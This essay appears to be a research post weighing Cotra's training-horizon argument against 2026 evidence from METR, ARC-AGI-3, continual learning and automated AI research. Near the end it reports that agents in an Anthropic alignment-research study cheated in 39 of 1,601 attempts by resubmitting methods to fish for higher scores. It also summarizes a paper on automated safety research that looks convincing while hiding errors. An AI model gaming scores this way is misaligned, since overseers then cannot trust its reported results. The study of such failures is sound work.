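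Training runs have lengthened much less than the tasks in METR's measurements. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020, the duration of the largest runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, or 2.7 over three years. Runs would have lengthened much more if developers had made the same number of successive updates and each update had waited for attempts that grew as fast as METR's task lengths. Developers must therefore have run attempts faster, overlapped them, made fewer updates or trained on shorter tasks.

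METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic found that the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Ability can apparently improve faster without compute growing correspondingly faster. But the index doesn't measure task length, and better algorithms may have replaced additional compute. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

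Estimating how the data and compute used in training grew with task length would require the number of training attempts, their length and the compute used in each stage for several successive models from the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic, which built the models in the table of METR's results, have not published these figures.

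## Whether fast learning of new skills needs long-horizon training

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because a transformative model would have to learn new skills quickly, and she thought training this ability might take years of feedback. METR's results are a poor test of this ability because developers can train a model on similar tasks beforehand. Unfamiliar games are a better test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, the best models went from almost no success to roughly human performance between March and September 2026.

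### The argument from evolution

Cotra's argument has four steps:

1. A transformative model must learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person.
2. Gradient descent learns far less efficiently than people do, and researchers are unlikely to design a method by hand that matches them.
3. Developers would therefore need meta-learning, in which gradient descent produces a model that has its own, faster way of learning.
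4. Evolution gave animals this ability by selecting good learners over many generations, which lasted months or years each. By default, it could take a similar amount of subjective time to tell which of two models is the better learner.

She pictured a model that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. It would have to either replace people in a wide range of jobs, which would require learning on the job, or do the hardest parts of research, which would require mastering new ideas with little human help. Gradient descent applies the same simple rule to every data point, whereas a person can reason about what a piece of information implies. Many animals also learn things their ancestors never encountered. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide blind people.

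In Cotra's sketch of long-horizon training, many copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, so that slightly more intelligent copies earned more reward. The longest attempts in the published training runs of 2026 lasted hours.

### How well the steps hold up

In 2022, Cotra dropped the requirement for human-like learning, at least for the first transformative models. The requirement may be unnecessary partly because developers can copy a trained model. If a model needs 1,000 years of practice to learn accountancy and a million copies then do the job, the practice comes to about nine hours per copy. But copying doesn't help with a skill that nobody can practise in advance, so the requirement is more convincing for new fields of research than for existing jobs.

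The claim about gradient descent still looks right, even for models already pretrained on a lot of text. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 53 billion tokens, a figure that is mostly an upper estimate. That amounts to about 530 subjective years, while a gifted student reaches a high level in competition maths within a few years.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring a long horizon from the length of a generation. Evolution needed a whole generation because its feedback came through survival and reproduction. An experimenter could compare two mice in an afternoon by timing how quickly they learn a maze, and a developer can score a model's progress throughout a task. Such quick tests might be poor proxies for learning over years, so a long horizon is still possible, but there is much less reason to expect one.

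Cotra also noted that people can pursue outcomes more than a generation away, which suggests that some abilities work over longer horizons than the one over which evolution selected them. AI Futures Project counts finding mates and avoiding predators among the long tasks that evolution prepared people for, though escaping a predator takes only minutes.

### A model that learns video games

Cotra tested her argument on a smaller case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need several hours to play a new game well, and she assumed a horizon of one hour. She guessed that the model would need to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Her usual formula then gives

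3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At her optimistic price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, this would cost $200 million. (The misprinted parameter count would give about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $4 billion.) She thought nobody had trained such a model because it would cost so much and wouldn't be especially valuable.

The calculation implies about 65 billion data points of an hour each, or 7.4 million years of play. Much of that play would have to come from different games, because a model that practises a single game can learn only that game. AI Futures Project points out that a billion video games don't exist. A program could generate many simple ones, but they might be too similar to teach general learning.

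Cotra also tried a much cheaper version, in which the model has only as many parameters as a mouse's genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. With one hour of play per parameter, training would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and cost a little under $3 million (she gives $2.25 million). Various attempts at meta-learning had not produced a model that learned such skills, which she considered substantial evidence against this version.

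### From few-shot learning to ARC-AGI-3

GPT-3 showed a limited kind of fast learning in 2020. A user could put a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model would often apply the same pattern to a new case. In this "few-shot learning", the model's parameters don't change, so what it learns lasts only while the examples remain in its context.

Next-token prediction can reward this ability, just as it rewards consistency across a story. If a document introduces an invented word and uses it again later, a model that works out the meaning from the first use will predict the later text better. Few-shot learning is therefore a form of meta-learning with a very short training horizon. But Cotra didn't think it came close to her video-game case, because most of GPT-3's tasks were ones a person already knew how to do from the description.

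The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a closer test. Each game is played on a 64 by 64 grid with up to 16 colours. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid, and must work out the rules and the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

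The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a person. If people need 10 actions for a level and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the public web. A harness is the software that passes each game frame to the model and determines what the model can remember.

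| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own features | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the foundation's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best launch score, 0.37%, under a stricter human baseline. Both scores are close to zero. The first level of a five-level game is worth one-fifteenth of that game's score, so a model that completed only that level, at human efficiency, in one game out of 13 would score 0.5%.

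Astra's score of 62.7% probably means that it failed some levels outright. Finishing every level with 26% more actions than people would give the same score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. With OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

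### How much of the gain is faster learning

Part of the difference between the scores comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and kept only the latest 175,000 characters of the conversation. At one character per cell, that is about 40 game frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 38.3% isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, because the public games are easier.

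Astra's results show the same effect. With OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning effort, it scored 96.7%, far above the 62.7% it reached at maximum effort on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with 62.7% rather than 99.9%. But the higher score is a fair measure of what Astra can learn when it retains its earlier reasoning. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that weren't developed for the benchmark and are open to all API users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

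The early scores may also have understated how well models could infer rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of these text versions, although it had scored 0.40% on the official benchmark. The researchers could not copy the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly, so the text versions may have been easier in other ways.

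Poor perception alone doesn't explain the low scores either. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games. With the harness, its score rose from zero to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another. The model could evidently read the first game's grid well enough to win, but it needed people to supply a strategy.

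### Differences from Cotra's example

ARC-AGI-3 games take people minutes, whereas Cotra had in mind games that take hours to learn. The ARC-AGI-3 games are also turn-based, with fixed rules and no element of chance. Commercial video games can also require fast reactions and strategies whose effects appear much later.

The benchmark also counts only actions and ignores the reasoning between them, so a model can think for thousands of tokens before each move without lowering its score. Cotra instead measured experience in subjective time, which would include that reasoning. Astra needed few actions in each game but a great deal of computation. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 per game if it covered all 55 semi-private games once, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

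The models are also much more general than the one in Cotra's example, so their total training compute is a poor check on her $200 million estimate. A company that trains a model for many purposes doesn't have a separate bill for learning games. If a game-learning model had to practise for 65 billion hours, Astra's success would be surprising, since Beam's whole reinforcement learning run had only about 80 million attempts. But OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures, and pretraining may have supplied much of what Astra needed.

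### What the models may have practised

Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's large gain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The company developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra covers how it played but not its training.

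Training may well have prepared models for earlier versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark. In a test of Google's Gemini 3, the prompt never mentioned the benchmark or which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the correct colours. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program confirms. The foundation designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to differ from the public ones partly for this reason.

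Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning considers these results consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on the genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made some broader gains.

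Whether the companies trained on similar games matters more for the breadth of the skill than for the horizon, because neither case involves episodes as long as an animal's generation. Practising millions of short games would be meta-learning much as Cotra described it, but with feedback after minutes. If the companies did no such practice, the ability came from their general training, whose published equivalents also use feedback that arrives within hours.

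The scores are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to learn over minutes without training on tasks that last years. They are much weaker evidence against the proportional rule, because the training horizon may have been as long as the games. In Beam's run, the median attempt lasted 12 minutes, longer than people usually needed for an ARC-AGI-3 game. Cotra assumed a horizon of an hour for video games and reserved horizons of months or years for learning that takes that long. A stricter test would involve a skill that takes far longer to learn than any attempt in the model's training lasted.

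### Learning that lasts

Astra learns a game within one context without changing its parameters, whereas a new employee may take months to learn a job and still has the skill the following year. Good notes can carry some of Astra's learning into a later session, and its notes were unusually compact, with a shorthand for positions, rules and plans. But a year of full-time work, at 2,000 hours and three tokens per subjective second, comes to about 22 million tokens, more than 20 times what fits in a million-token context. Notes also work better for rules that can be put into words than for skills that take practice, such as judging which experiment is worth running.

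The alternative is continual learning, in which the model's parameters keep changing after deployment. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains the main obstacle, "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what the parameters stored before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. In people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

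The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a huge problem that would take more than a few years to solve, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In March 2026, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still described AI systems as unable to learn once deployed, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*. They proposed a controller that would switch a system between learning by observation and learning by trial and error, but had not yet shown that this design achieves continual learning.

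Narrower systems can already learn this way. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, as 25 product configurations entered production. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones or keeping all the old data. Cost-related measures fell by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that forgetting is manageable in a real factory, but these models make only one kind of prediction, and learning a whole job is a much broader problem.

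Whether lasting learning needs long-horizon training may depend on how soon the developer can test what the model has learned. Suppose a model works at a company for six months and decides each evening what to remember. If it gets feedback only on its final month's performance, the horizon is several months. If the developer can test the next morning whether the previous day's notes helped, the horizon is about a day, and the model could practise on many short assignments. The next-day test would still miss some lessons, such as a note about how one customer sets its annual budget, which might be useful only once, eleven months later.

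## How long feedback takes in science and AI research

When forecasters call work transformative, they usually mean research. Cotra pictures an "automated scientist/engineer" that speeds up the development of technologies such as atomically precise manufacturing much more than tenfold. Karnofsky imagines systems that automate everything people do to advance science, including asking questions, doing analyses and writing papers. The horizon such a model would need depends on how soon a researcher can tell whether a piece of work is good, which takes minutes for some parts of a project and years for others.

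### Feedback times by type of research

Code gives some of the quickest feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude, the company's model, found the cause in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. This would normally have taken a person two to three days.

Training a small model takes longer than a simple test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) allowed about 30 minutes on one GPU for each experiment. Large runs take weeks or months. Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam lasted four weeks, and OpenAI Five trained for ten months.

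The time needed to check a proof depends on how it is written. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this. Experts have to read other proofs, which typically takes months or years for major results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

A laboratory experiment lasts as long as its cells or chemicals take to react, and a clinical trial lasts as long as its patients take to respond to treatment. Anthropic expects more powerful AI to make clinical trials more productive, but points out that intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

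It can also take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Anthropic notes that ideas that change the whole field of AI arrive years apart, so researchers have few examples to learn from, even over a long career.

Waiting for results adds almost nothing to effective horizon length (H), as with slow business decisions. But if each laboratory experiment takes three months, a model can learn from only four successive results a year, so calendar time may limit its training more than computation does.

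### Why AI research has shorter loops

AI research happens mostly on computers, and a program can score many of its results. Anthropic argues that the field advances mainly through small steps, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, most of the work has fairly quick feedback.

The largest reported gains are on tasks of this kind. Before every release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.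 The results don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and UC Berkeley gave agents more freedom. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to find training methods that correct ten faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it, and used the model's scores on three to five benchmarks to plan its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

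For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The result may reflect the value of quick feedback as much as the agents' ability.

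The agents did no better in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea than in 30 runs that didn't. This suggests that a good first choice matters little when another attempt is quick. Five agents working for 48 hours tried roughly 150 methods per fault, so each agent tried one about every 1.6 hours. But some faults may appear only when a model works for days. If each test took three days, the same five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety research will progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

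In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If that share also holds at the 35% success rate the agents eventually reached on such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% of them without help. An intervention gives the agent feedback partway through a task, so success with help is weak evidence that an agent can work for eight hours without correction.

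### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, computer-checked proofs can shorten the wait for feedback. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and reported that correctness was hard to establish without expert review (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). By August, the company had released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years, each with a complete proof in Lean (Quartz, 2026).

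In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organized into 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt (The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American).

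These claims come from OpenAI, and no outside group had verified them as a whole at publication. Many of the proofs are in Lean, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others could contain errors. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. Someone still has to check that the formal statement in each Lean proof means the same as the theorem in the manuscript.

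Even a perfect proof checker can't determine whether a theorem matters. Mathematicians had already judged, often over decades, which long-standing open problems mattered, so the model didn't have to learn to do so. If the proofs are right, the manuscripts are therefore good evidence that a model can do hard research when someone supplies a worthwhile question, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the question itself.

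### Choosing problems and recognising dead ends

OpenAI's staff still mostly decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. The automated researcher that the company hopes to have by March 2028 would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers,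 after months of work on the questions, then graded the agents' papers.

The agents handled all the engineering. They debugged GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Many of the failures were in deciding the direction of the project. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests, and then used the remaining days to argue that no such approach could work. The agents' own reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

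These failures fit the view that research judgement requires training on long projects. However, the agents also made mistakes that quick feedback could probably correct, such as exceeding page limits and leaving more than half of their model budget unspent.

The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches. Some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

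Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

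Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researchers' decisions left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With rates of 64% and 20%, a model would match researchers overall only if about 68% of the researchers' decisions were poor. The judge also had to guess how the suggestions would have turned out, because nobody carried them out. Still, a developer could use this method to give quick feedback on research decisions, since the slow part of each session has already happened.

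Slow feedback on research is also noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This implies that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and that their decisions had a correlation of only about 1/3. If two groups of about 18 committees each averaged their decisions, the two averages would have a correlation of 0.9. Because a single decision is so noisy, Cotra's definition gives a longer horizon for learning from acceptance decisions than for writing one paper. Even an average of 18 committees would measure only reviewers' opinions, which can differ from how useful the work turns out to be.

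### Fast proxies for slow outcomes

Researchers can avoid some of the wait by testing an idea on a small model first. This worked for Chen and colleagues when the larger model was up to 4.7 times the size of the original. It worked less well in another Anthropic project, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers recovered about 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells, so the 97% overstated what the agents had achieved.

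One remedy is to experiment on the large model itself when the training run is small enough. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Experimenting on the large model removes the problem of scale, but the audit is still a proxy for how the model behaves with real users.

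Using several proxies also helps. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise, whereas methods that improved scores on several benchmarks usually did. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that simulates hostile conversations with the model, and its scores improved along with the benchmark scores. When the researchers required agents to try more novel methods, the new methods matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In Petri's simulations, however, they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two proxies can therefore show the same general trend but rank methods differently.

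A quick score also makes it easy to mistake luck for progress. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary at random, the highest will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, about two-thirds of the time by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score. The unseen benchmark protects against lucky scores, but only if nobody uses it repeatedly to choose between methods.

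Reviewers' predictions could provide quick feedback on whole projects. Kirgis and colleagues report that AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts found, and they think a reliable AI reviewer could allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers in the study were poor, so it can't show whether the reviewers recognise good work or reject everything. The most lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Training on such a verdict would probably make this worse.

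Before the experiment, ten of twelve collaborators correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of eleven wrongly expected them to get stuck on technical errors.

Sometimes no quick check reveals an error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that both people and agents miss. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had made the next model safe.

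### Which horizon band each kind of research falls in

At three tokens per subjective second, Cotra's short band covers up to about 3,000 tokens of work per piece of feedback, and the medium band up to about 3 million. The table gives rough estimates for an agent that processes 100 tokens per second and works for one hour in each small experiment and a tenth of the time in a six-day project.

| Work | Tokens before feedback | Subjective time | Band |
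|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a citation or fixing a line of code | Under 3,000 | Under 17 minutes | Short |
| Small training experiment | 360,000 | 33 hours | Medium |
| Proof that a computer can check | 1.1 million | 4 days | Medium |
| Six-day project, graded only at the end | 5.2 million | 20 days | Long |
| Choosing a research direction | Unknown | Probably months or years | Long |

Laboratory experiments and clinical trials may fall in the short or medium band if the model only designs them and the results are clear, no matter how long they take to arrive.

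A transformative speed-up may not require automating the work in the long band. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If people keep 5% of the work for themselves and AI does the rest fifty times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 14 times as fast, which is above Cotra's threshold of ten. If people keep 10%, research can become at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. This calculation ignores the time large training runs take and any shortage of computing power, which OpenAI expects may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.
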